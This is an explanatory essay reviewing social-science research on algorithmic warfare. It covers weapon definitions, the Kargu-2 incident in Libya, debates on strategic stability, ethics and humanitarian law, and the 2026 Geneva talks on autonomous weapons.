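# "Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme": the AutoNorms team's review of research on AI in war

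## What the article is and what it means by algorithmic warfare

Algorithmic warfare is the integration of algorithms, from simple automated routines to artificial intelligence (AI), into armed conflict. *Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme* (2023) is a 23-page review of what social scientists have written about it. Its authors are Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts, and they write mainly for scholars of International Relations (IR), the academic study of politics between states and across borders. The article appeared online in the journal *Global Society* on 1 October 2023. It introduces a special issue, "The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare", published in the journal's first issue of 2024 (pages 1–155). A European Research Council grant funded the work, and a Leverhulme Trust fellowship covered Watts's part.

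The European grant paid for AutoNorms, a project that Bode led at the University of Southern Denmark from August 2020 to July 2025. It studied how weaponised AI changes norms on the use of force, a norm being a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, whether or not it is written into law. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, IR scholars had looked for norms too narrowly, mostly in international law and diplomatic forums. AutoNorms also looked at practices, on the theory that patterned ways of designing, testing and operating weapons make norms too. It planned to study four settings (military, transnational political, dual-use technology and popular imagination) in the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Norms and popular images of AI are also among the four main debates in the review.

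### Automated, autonomous, and not necessarily AI

The article's abstract defines its subject as the integration of algorithms into international armed conflict, and counts automated, autonomous and AI technologies among the algorithms. According to the endnotes, automated and autonomous systems can both perform some tasks without human input once someone has activated them. Citing the roboticist Alan Winfield, Bode and colleagues write that automation implies less sophistication than autonomy because an automated system follows a pre-programmed sequence of actions.

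According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a longer study that the article cites, an autonomous system is more sophisticated than an automated one because it takes in its surroundings through sensors, searches the data for patterns and chooses between several courses of action towards a goal that a programmer has set. Bode and Watts also warn that the labels are political. Someone defending a weapon in a diplomatic meeting may prefer "automated" even where "autonomous" would fit, because "automated" sounds more familiar and predictable.

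"Algorithmic Warfare" puts little weight on this distinction. It argues that both kinds of technology, once used in military decision-making and targeting, cause similar problems for human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a particular use of force, because both make the system more complex. That is partly true, but a weapon that compares radar signals with a stored list is not very complicated, and its user still gives up some control. Bode and Watts's study seems to make the better argument. These weapons match sensor readings against a target profile, a pattern of data that represents a type of target. The person who launches one knows the type of target and the search area, but may not know which object will fit the pattern, when it will do so, or what will be near it by then. It makes little difference to this uncertainty whether the matching software follows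 a fixed script or has some latitude.

The size of the gap depends on what the operator still has to do. Bode and Watts adapt a five-step scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. On the first two steps, a human is "in the loop" and either deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack or picks a target from a list the system has generated. On the next two, the human is "on the loop" and either approves a target the system has found or has a limited time to veto the attack. On the last step, the system selects and attacks targets by itself.

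The article's endnotes define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a system able to make targeting "decisions" (the article's quotation marks) without immediate human intervention. Such a system may or may not use AI. The Israeli-made Harpy shows that a weapon can be an AWS without AI. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area and then dives on a target, and work on it began in the 1980s. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, it can fly for nine hours, searching for radio frequencies that its users specified in advance. When it finds a match, it can home in on the radar without immediate supervision. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. None of this requires machine learning. Of the 24 loitering munitions in the catalogue, Bode and Watts found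 references to AI for two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

### Where the term comes from, and what its breadth costs

The phrase was first used about domestic security rather than weapons. In 2009 the political geographer Louise Amoore published "Algorithmic War", an article about how the "war on terror" was conducted at home, using software that looked for suspicious associations between people, places and events at borders and in everyday transactions. The violence it described consisted mostly of sorting people into the safe and the risky.

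By the time Lucy Suchman published *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the US Department of Defense was itself using the term "algorithmic warfare". Its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, worked to automate the analysis of drone footage. Suchman, a scholar of science and technology studies, examined the project alongside evidence against American claims of precision in counterterrorism. If the categories analysts use to recognise threats are unsound, processing footage faster spreads the error. She concluded that automated analysis can only worsen operations that are already "at once discriminatory and indiscriminate in their targeting" and for which nobody is accountable. Because Maven's software did not fire weapons, a study confined to autonomous weapon systems (AWS) would have left it out.

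The main advantage of a broad definition is that it includes decision support systems, the software that sorts data, finds patterns or suggests targets to military staff who then decide. The case for including them has grown stronger since the review was published. Watts and Ølgaard (2026), in *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, urge researchers to study how armies use such systems in current conflicts, and not only "killer robots". A broad definition also lets scholars begin research without first settling whether a given munition is "truly" autonomous.

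The term "algorithmic warfare" is imprecise, which is a problem especially for lawyers. A treaty has to say which weapons it prohibits, and "algorithms in war" covers a navigation aid as well as a weapon that selects its own targets. Even that second category is hard to define. In a 2021 article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the journalist James Vincent pointed out that if a killer robot is any machine that targets combatants without human oversight, a land mine is one. The broad term suits a survey of research, such as this review, better than it suits a legal rule, and it would be unfair to expect the review to provide the precision a rule needs.

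### The weapons and the literature under review

The article covers the state of the technology and the theories about it. Loitering munitions illustrate the technology well because so many armies have bought them. On the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) listed Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the wars where fighters had used them. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan seems to have aimed them first at Armenian radars and missile launchers, and later at artillery, supply lines and groups of soldiers.

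In an endnote, Bode and colleagues point out that companies describe these weapons inconsistently. Manufacturers say a person must assess and authorise each strike, but their marketing also hints at a latent ability to strike without one. The evidence comes from Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 systems, at least eight of which have some form of target recognition software, according to their makers or analysts. This evidence is thin because Watts and Bode relied on news reports, social media, press releases, and brochures that present what companies want buyers to believe. The two researchers had never seen the weapons tested and could not know the rules of engagement under which armies use them.

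The abstract describes the article as a "critical review" but mentions no search terms, databases or rules of inclusion. The reference list has roughly 140 works, most of them from the decade before publication and the oldest a 1978 article on strategic stability. All but one have English titles, and eleven are by members of the author team, who are reviewing a field they also contribute to. The list still covers a wide range, including work by military strategists and international lawyers, scholarship on *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and a study of what Google's machine-learning platform TensorFlow means for the military.

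Bode and colleagues divide this material into four debates:

- The debate on strategic stability concerns whether algorithms give rival states new reasons to strike first or to escalate a crisis.
- The ethical debate is about whether it can be right to leave a decision to kill to a machine, and who answers for the result.
- Under law and norms, scholars dispute whether existing law can govern these technologies and how their use alters what states regard as acceptable.
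- Work on popular imaginaries, the collectively held pictures of what a technology is and what future it will bring, deals with the influence of films, news and political talk on how people think about AI in war.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the country's civil war, sent the Security Council a 548-page report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). One paragraph made headlines around the world. It concerns an offensive that the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, launched in March 2020 against forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and soldiers as they retreated. It added that these systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator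 and the munition".

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It weighs about seven kilograms, has a range of ten kilometres and can fly for half an hour. If it did select and attack soldiers by itself, this may have been the first such attack by a weapon that uses machine learning. The Panel's text does not establish that it did, because the word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or remotely piloted drones attacked any particular convoy. The statement that the weapon was programmed to work without a data link also describes what it could do rather than how it was used. Bode and Watts concluded that outsiders could not tell whether it was operating in autonomous or manual mode.

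The Panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties", which Vincent took to mean Haftar's troops, but in the paragraph as Rešlová reproduces it, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir air defence systems and seems to refer to them. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a footnote citing only one confidential source.

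STM's statements do not settle the matter. Before the story broke, the company advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards its chief executive insisted that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button, and new brochures limited its autonomy to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM changed its description of the drone but most likely not the drone itself. The timing supports them, though this is still an inference from advertising. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats both kinds of statement with about the same skepticism. An autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a remotely controlled one. More technical detail might not help much, according to the commentary, because if the Kargu-2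 only locked on to moving objects and followed them, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile than to what most people mean by a killer robot.

The incident can still illustrate how the four debates cover different questions. Bode and colleagues cite the Panel's report, but the questions that follow do not come from their article.

A scholar of strategic stability would start with the foreign powers involved in Libya. Turkey and Russia backed opposing sides, and the government's forces had used the Kargu-2 against a Russian-designed Pantsir. The scholar would ask whether escalation becomes more tempting when a cheap munition can destroy an ally's air defences and needs no data link that an enemy could jam.

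The retreat is the troubling part for an ethicist. If the software did choose a fleeing man because he matched a pattern, did anybody decide that he should die? If nobody did, and he was a civilian driver, who is to blame?

A lawyer would want to know whether the weapon could recognise someone trying to surrender, since the law of armed conflict allows attacks on retreating soldiers but not on those who surrender. The lawyer might also object to the article's definition. The abstract uses the phrase "international armed conflict", which in law means a war between states, but Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), classed the fighting in Libya as apparently a non-international armed conflict. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude Libya, though Bode and colleagues probably mean the phrase more loosely. A scholar of norms would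 look instead at how other governments reacted, because a practice can come to seem normal if nobody protests.

Someone who studies imaginaries would collect the headlines. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) included the caveat "if confirmed", but beneath a title that most readers would remember better. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) has no such caveat. It opens with Libyan forces sending out Kargu-2s to hunt people down on 27 March 2020, and calls this the first known operation of its kind. In the Panel's text, 27 March is the day the prime minister announced the offensive, and the attacks are undated, described only as happening "subsequently".

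## The debates on strategic stability and on ethics

The concept of strategic stability comes from the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It is the subject of the oldest work in the review's reference list, a 1978 article by the political scientist John Steinbruner. A balance between two nuclear powers is usually called stable when neither would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. This holds as long as each could absorb an attack and still hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Steinbruner thought other analysts applied the idea too narrowly, because they counted the missiles that would survive an attack but neglected the headquarters, communication links and people needed to fire them. These are easier to destroy than the missiles, and a leader who expects to lose them has a reason to fire early.

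His criticism applies well to AI, since much of the AI that worries later authors would be used in warning, intelligence and command. Bode and colleagues take the debate to be about the implications of algorithmic warfare in general, and several of the works they cite concern conventional weapons such as drones. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) connect the conventional and nuclear sides of the debate. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist and Frank Sauer a political scientist, and both want a ban on AWS. They distinguish arms-race instability, in which one side's new weapons provoke the other to build more, from crisis instability, in which the weapons give a government reasons to attack before it can check its information.

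### How algorithms could make war more likely

Most of the arguments start with speed. A drone that decides for itself can act faster than a remotely piloted one, which has to wait for its operator's commands to arrive over a radio link. This is an advantage in combat, so once one side has it, the other has a reason to copy it. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep a role only where a few seconds of transmission and a few minutes of thought would not lose the fight. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to do so.

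In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, long enough for someone to doubt the warning. In the crisis that Altmann and Sauer imagine, with opposing drone swarms close together, software would have a fraction of a second to distinguish a rocket flame from a glint of sunlight.

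Speed is central to "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly may authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. He also argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Both can be true, because faster weapons reduce the decision time that faster detection adds.

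Another worry is that two systems could each work as designed but interact harmfully. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played a large part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer think that opposing swarms could get into a similar loop, with each side mistaking the other's evasive or defensive moves for an attack. Armies cannot test in advance how their systems will interact with the enemy's software, and no authority above states could suspend the fighting as circuit breakers suspend trading.

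Horowitz replies to such arguments that militaries test their systems rigorously because they want them to work. That does not fully answer the worry, since testing one's own software would not show how it interacts with the enemy's. The analogy with markets shows that such loops happen, but not how often they would happen between weapons, because commanders have much stronger reasons to control their weapons than a bookseller has to watch a price. Altmann and Sauer themselves expect no such escalation where only one side has autonomous swarms.

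Algorithms could also threaten the weapons that make retaliation possible. Drones, and software that combines data from many sensors, might track mobile missile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. In a 2020 article, James Johnson argues that the combined numbers, coordination and speed of drone swarms raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Horowitz doubts that a disarming strike would work. A launcher moves between when a drone spots it and when a missile lands, and the attacker would have to hit nearly all the launchers at once. Underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly.

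These are good reasons to think that the strike would fail, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would fear it. Fear is enough for Altmann and Sauer's argument, which is that the mere possibility of such a strike would make nuclear rivals more nervous, even though an attacker might have little confidence in it.

The last main argument is about deliberate war. Uncrewed weapons make an attack politically easier because the attacker's soldiers stay at home. Small drones are cheap, and a swarm coming from several directions is hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer admit that governments do not use a weapon more often just because it is cheap, but they think the combination favours whoever attacks first.

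Horowitz writes that the evidence does not support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. He predicts instead that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to do so than the United States, and thinks that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fits the pattern. If he is right, a country that uses AI to hunt a rival's submarines gives that rival a reason to automate its nuclear forces.

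Other recent authors disagree about whether the effect on stability is positive or negative. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that emerging technologies strain the classic theory because they can achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, spread to more states and disturb leaders' judgment in a crisis. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Nuke*, points out that some of these technologies may strengthen defences, especially if arms control limits the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers.

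In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) shift the debate from the use of AI on the battlefield to its use in deciding whether to go to war. They see two ways AI could take part in that decision. An automated defence might respond to an apparent attack and start a war, or leaders might rely on software that predicts what an enemy will do. Governments have mostly promised to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024. Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough, because the human may know little beyond the software's output. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, often rivals, and each may run its own systems, so a president could have minutes to choose between several conflicting machine assessments.

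### Is there an AI arms race?

Bode and colleagues cite authors on both sides of this question. Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, name the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors. They warn that autonomous weapons will spread quickly, help terrorists and strengthen authoritarian rulers, and they ask where the public debate is while spending soars. Edward Geist argued in a 2016 article that it was already too late to prevent the race. He thought some military use of AI was inevitable and wanted states to concentrate on limiting its dangers.

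Heather Roff objected in 2019 that talk of an arms race misrepresents how countries compete. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, agrees in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must also come from their rivalry, and the rivals must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

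Scharre accepts that the United States and China may meet the other conditions, so his case depends on spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

Scharre's figure does not fully support this argument, because Wallace's test concerns growth and a share of one year's budget cannot show how fast spending is growing. The test also concerns total military spending. Ten percent of $700 billion is $70 billion, fourteen times the AI figure, so the Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending in a year without coming near Wallace's threshold. By that standard, AI could hardly cause an arms race until it took up a large part of the budget. Scharre has shown that AI was not driving an arms race in Wallace's sense in 2020, but Haner and Garcia's claim that states compete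 to build autonomous weapons could still be true. Scharre does not deny this competition, and even accepts the phrase "arms race in speed", using "arms race" in its looser biological sense.

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The danger is that governments afraid of falling behind will field systems before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The example counts against Horowitz's trust in military testing, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

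Scharre advised governments not to claim that an AI arms race was under way, because the claim encourages haste. The American government has not followed this advice. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Lawfare quotes him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Erskine and Miller add a commercial motive. OpenAI and Google have invoked competition with China while lobbying for the right to train their models on copyrighted material. Whether or not there was a race in 2021, powerful people now act as though there is one, which is enough to create the pressure to rush that Scharre feared.

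### Could machines spare civilians?

The ethical debate does not depend on whether autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. The best-known defender of these weapons in that debate is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or vengefulness. A robot has none of these feelings and does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was more certain of its target. Arkin would require robots to behave better than human soldiers, but not perfectly. He does not claim that existing machines meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium while researchers find out whether robots can.

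The United States made a wider version of the argument in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper listed munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated targeting, and systems that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. Only automated targeting clearly requires a machine to select whom or what to attack, so someone who wants to ban AWS could accept most of the list.

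Arkin's claim and the most common reply to it both depend entirely on what machines can do. Altmann and Sauer report the critics' view that AI cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and will not be able to for the foreseeable future. Such predictions are risky when image recognition keeps improving. Better recognition often won't resolve the hard cases, though, because a system may identify a rifle perfectly without establishing whether the man holding it is a fighter, a guard or a farmer. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare soldiers and machines in the same kinds of situations, including ones in which the enemy tries to deceive them.

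Even a favourable result would not show whether autonomous weapons reduce total harm. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians per strike, but governments ordered three times as many strikes because their own soldiers were safe, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument is about how a weapon behaves once a war has begun, so defending it also requires answering Altmann and Sauer's argument that such weapons make war easier to choose.

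### Human dignity

In a 2019 article, "Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First", Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer advised campaigners for a ban against relying mainly on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument would fail if engineers solved the problem. An objection based on human dignity would still hold, because it applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, and it protects combatants as well as civilians.

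The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether that particular killing is justified. In his view, a machine can carry out a rule but cannot appreciate the value of the life it ends. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person whom an algorithm has marked for death becomes an object to process, with no chance to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concludes that the ethical and strategic concerns together outweigh the military benefits of unrestricted autonomy.

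Dieter Birnbacher, another philosopher, answers that the objection stretches the idea of dignity too far. People under bombardment suffer terror and helplessness, and it makes little difference to them whether a pilot, a remote operator or a computer chose the target. If bombardment violates their dignity, it does so with older weapons too. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller disputes the critics' picture of human soldiers. Critics of autonomous weapons, he argues, imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion, while psychologists describe people who misperceive, panic and hate. Human soldiers can also kill without weighing the value of a life, for example when they fire at a shape in the dark.

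Heller's reply works well against claims about what human soldiers usually do, but less well against Asaro, who could say that a soldier who kills without thinking also does wrong, and that the soldier at least could have thought. Birnbacher's point is harder to answer. A shell fired over a hill kills people its crew never see, and few opponents of AWS want to ban artillery on grounds of dignity. They need a relevant difference, and the best candidate is that the machine itself selects which people to kill. That would confine the objection to weapons aimed at people, leaving it with little force against a munition that attacks an unattended radar.

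### Who is responsible?

If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the commander may not have foreseen it, and the programmer may have warned that it could happen. Altmann and Sauer note that the machine cannot be court-martialled. Better machines would make such cases rarer but would not make it clearer whom to blame. The debate on law covers the legal side of this problem. The moral side also arises when a person formally makes the decision.

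In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash and protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, while Elish drew attention to the automation, which had given them little practice and then left them to deal with a confusing emergency.

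Horowitz uses the same crash to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. He says the pilots believed an autopilot that indicated they were not crashing. That is hard to reconcile with the official investigation, which found that the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Elish's reading fits the facts better. It also leads to a different remedy, because training operators to be more sceptical does little to help an operator who receives control too late.

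Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* cites Israeli intelligence officers who said that algorithmic systems helped to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as potential targets, and that officers had about 20 seconds to decide whether a target was legitimate. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, a human was in the loop each time but had almost no chance to catch a mistake in 20 seconds, and could easily be blamed for missing one.

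Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection to which Bode contributed, that such decision support systems redistribute responsibility in unforeseen ways. One contributor, Marijn Hoijtink, sees a further difficulty in treating wars as laboratories. Armies that regard failure as a necessary step towards better technology can describe a bad outcome as a lesson for the next experiment, without anyone having to answer for it.

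Erskine and Miller extend the problem to political leaders, who may be tempted to act as though a system that advised them could bear the blame for a war. Part of their argument assumes that language models only imitate reasoning. That assumption is disputable but unnecessary, because a leader who follows excellent advice still chose to follow it. The contributors they introduce disagree about how relying on such advice affects the people who take it. Neil Renic fears that leaders will lose the moral judgment and sense of tragedy that deciding to go to war requires. Karina Vold thinks software could support judgment by narrowing the options and compensating for fatigue.

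Horowitz describes an older experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that gives some support to the pessimists. People monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

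## The debates on law and norms and on popular images of AI in war

The review treats law and norms as a single debate about how algorithmic warfare relates to the laws and norms of war. Five years earlier, Bode and Huelss, who also co-wrote the review, had argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that law and norms shape each other but are not identical. They also argued that most scholars of autonomous weapons looked only at the law, asking whether the weapons complied with existing rules and what further rules states might write.

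### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law governing conduct in armed conflict. For its main rules, the article's endnotes refer to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction (Articles 48, 51(2) and 52(2)) means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property.
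- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)) forbids an attack if the harm it can be expected to do to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions (Article 57) are the steps that planners and commanders must take beforehand, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons that limit the harm to civilians.

Software might satisfy the rule of distinction if its only targets were radars or warships. Proportionality is harder because the treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan, and it may disappear an hour later if the enemy retreats by another road. A munition already in the air would not account for the change unless someone sent it new information. Article 57(2)(b) also obliges attackers to call off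 a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, which is difficult if nobody is monitoring the strike.

A few rules ban certain weapons altogether. Article 51(4) prohibits means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The same endnote cites "Art 31/2", but Article 31 covers medical aircraft over neutral countries. Bode and colleagues probably meant Article 35(2), which bans weapons that cause superfluous injury. Most autonomous weapons would pass these tests in at least some settings, so lawyers argue mainly about how armies may use them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which also applies in civil wars such as Libya's.

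### Is existing law enough?

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, one function at a time, leaving no obvious point at which a treaty could draw a line. They also argued that the states most able to build the weapons would be the least likely to sign or comply, and that a ban could lead to more deaths if the machines proved more accurate than soldiers. They preferred to rely on existing rules and on the legal reviews states conduct before adopting a new weapon, and proposed that the United States develop standards for testing and use and share them in the hope that other countries would adopt them.

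This plan depends heavily on the reviews. Governments review their own weapons, mostly in secret, and have an interest in passing them. They also review each weapon before anyone knows where a commander will send it.

In *Heed the Call*, a 2018 report for Human Rights Watch, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on the basis of the Martens Clause. The clause first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention, and Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I repeats it. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Docherty argued that fully autonomous weapons conflict with the principles of humanity because machines cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity. She argued that they also conflict with the public conscience because opinion polls show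 opposition to giving machines the decision to kill, and scientists, religious leaders and many governments oppose it too.

Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. If the clause did not settle the question for nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to settle it for drones. It works better as a reason for states to write a treaty, as Docherty urged them to do.

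In 2021 the ICRC took a position between the two. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and use near civilians. In their study of loitering munitions, Bode and Watts make overlapping recommendations but are stricter on machine learning, which they would keep out of these weapons' targeting functions altogether.

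Anderson and Waxman seem right that existing law already forbids the worst uses. A commander who released a swarm over a crowded city with orders to attack anything warm would break it. But the law does not specify how long a weapon may search, or over how large an area, before its user no longer knows enough to judge an attack. Limits like the ICRC's would turn a vague duty into something an inspector could check, which seems a better argument for a new treaty than the Martens Clause. The gradual arrival of autonomy is not a strong objection to such limits, since legislators set speed limits even though cars get faster gradually.

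### Who answers in court

A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so if a commander expected a munition to hit a radar and it hit an ambulance, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The doctrine of command responsibility does not solve this problem, because it applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a munition cannot commit a crime.

A state can be responsible even if no one had criminal intent. Berenice Boutin, an international law specialist cited by Bode and colleagues, argued in 2023 that a state is responsible for the wrongful use of military AI, and may also be responsible if it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with the law. Anderson and Waxman likewise thought that critics focused too much on prosecuting individuals, and that this focus might block machines that would reduce harm to civilians.

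State responsibility closes the accountability gap in theory, but to invoke it, a victim's government needs a court with jurisdiction and evidence of what the software did. The attacking army usually holds that evidence. Requiring armies to keep records of each engagement would probably help victims more than another theory of who is to blame.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots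 agree to more talks* (2026).

They did not succeed. Early on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of government experts will report on it in 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block any decision. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the other states had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called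 the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Three days later Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addressed the UN Security Council. According to the title of her published statement (ICRC, 2026), no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might still stigmatise them but, as Anderson and Waxman predicted, it would not bind the countries that build most of them.

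### How practice could make norms first

Armies continue to buy and use weapons while diplomats talk. International relations scholars usually explain new norms as the result of public argument, in which campaigners persuade some governments, these persuade others, and eventually most states accept a standard such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bode and Huelss object that this explanation leaves out norms that arise in practice, without public debate.

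The AutoNorms team distinguishes fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well in an organisation. The guns that defend warships against missiles illustrate how a procedural norm could become a fundamental one. Crews have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so engineers add an automatic mode, and the navy trains crews to supervise the gun instead of aiming it. Other navies buy similar guns and copy the training, and within a generation supervision is the procedural norm for a competent crew. When diplomats later agree that humans must keep "control" over weapons, somebody has to define control, and the crews' routine is a ready definition. A practice adopted for efficiency then determines what the moral principle requires, without any debate.

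Bode and Huelss expected such practices to make binding rules harder to agree on. The outcome in Geneva fits their prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Russia and the United States want to develop these weapons without restrictions. That would explain their resistance to binding rules even if practice had no effect on norms.

### Air defence systems and loitering munitions

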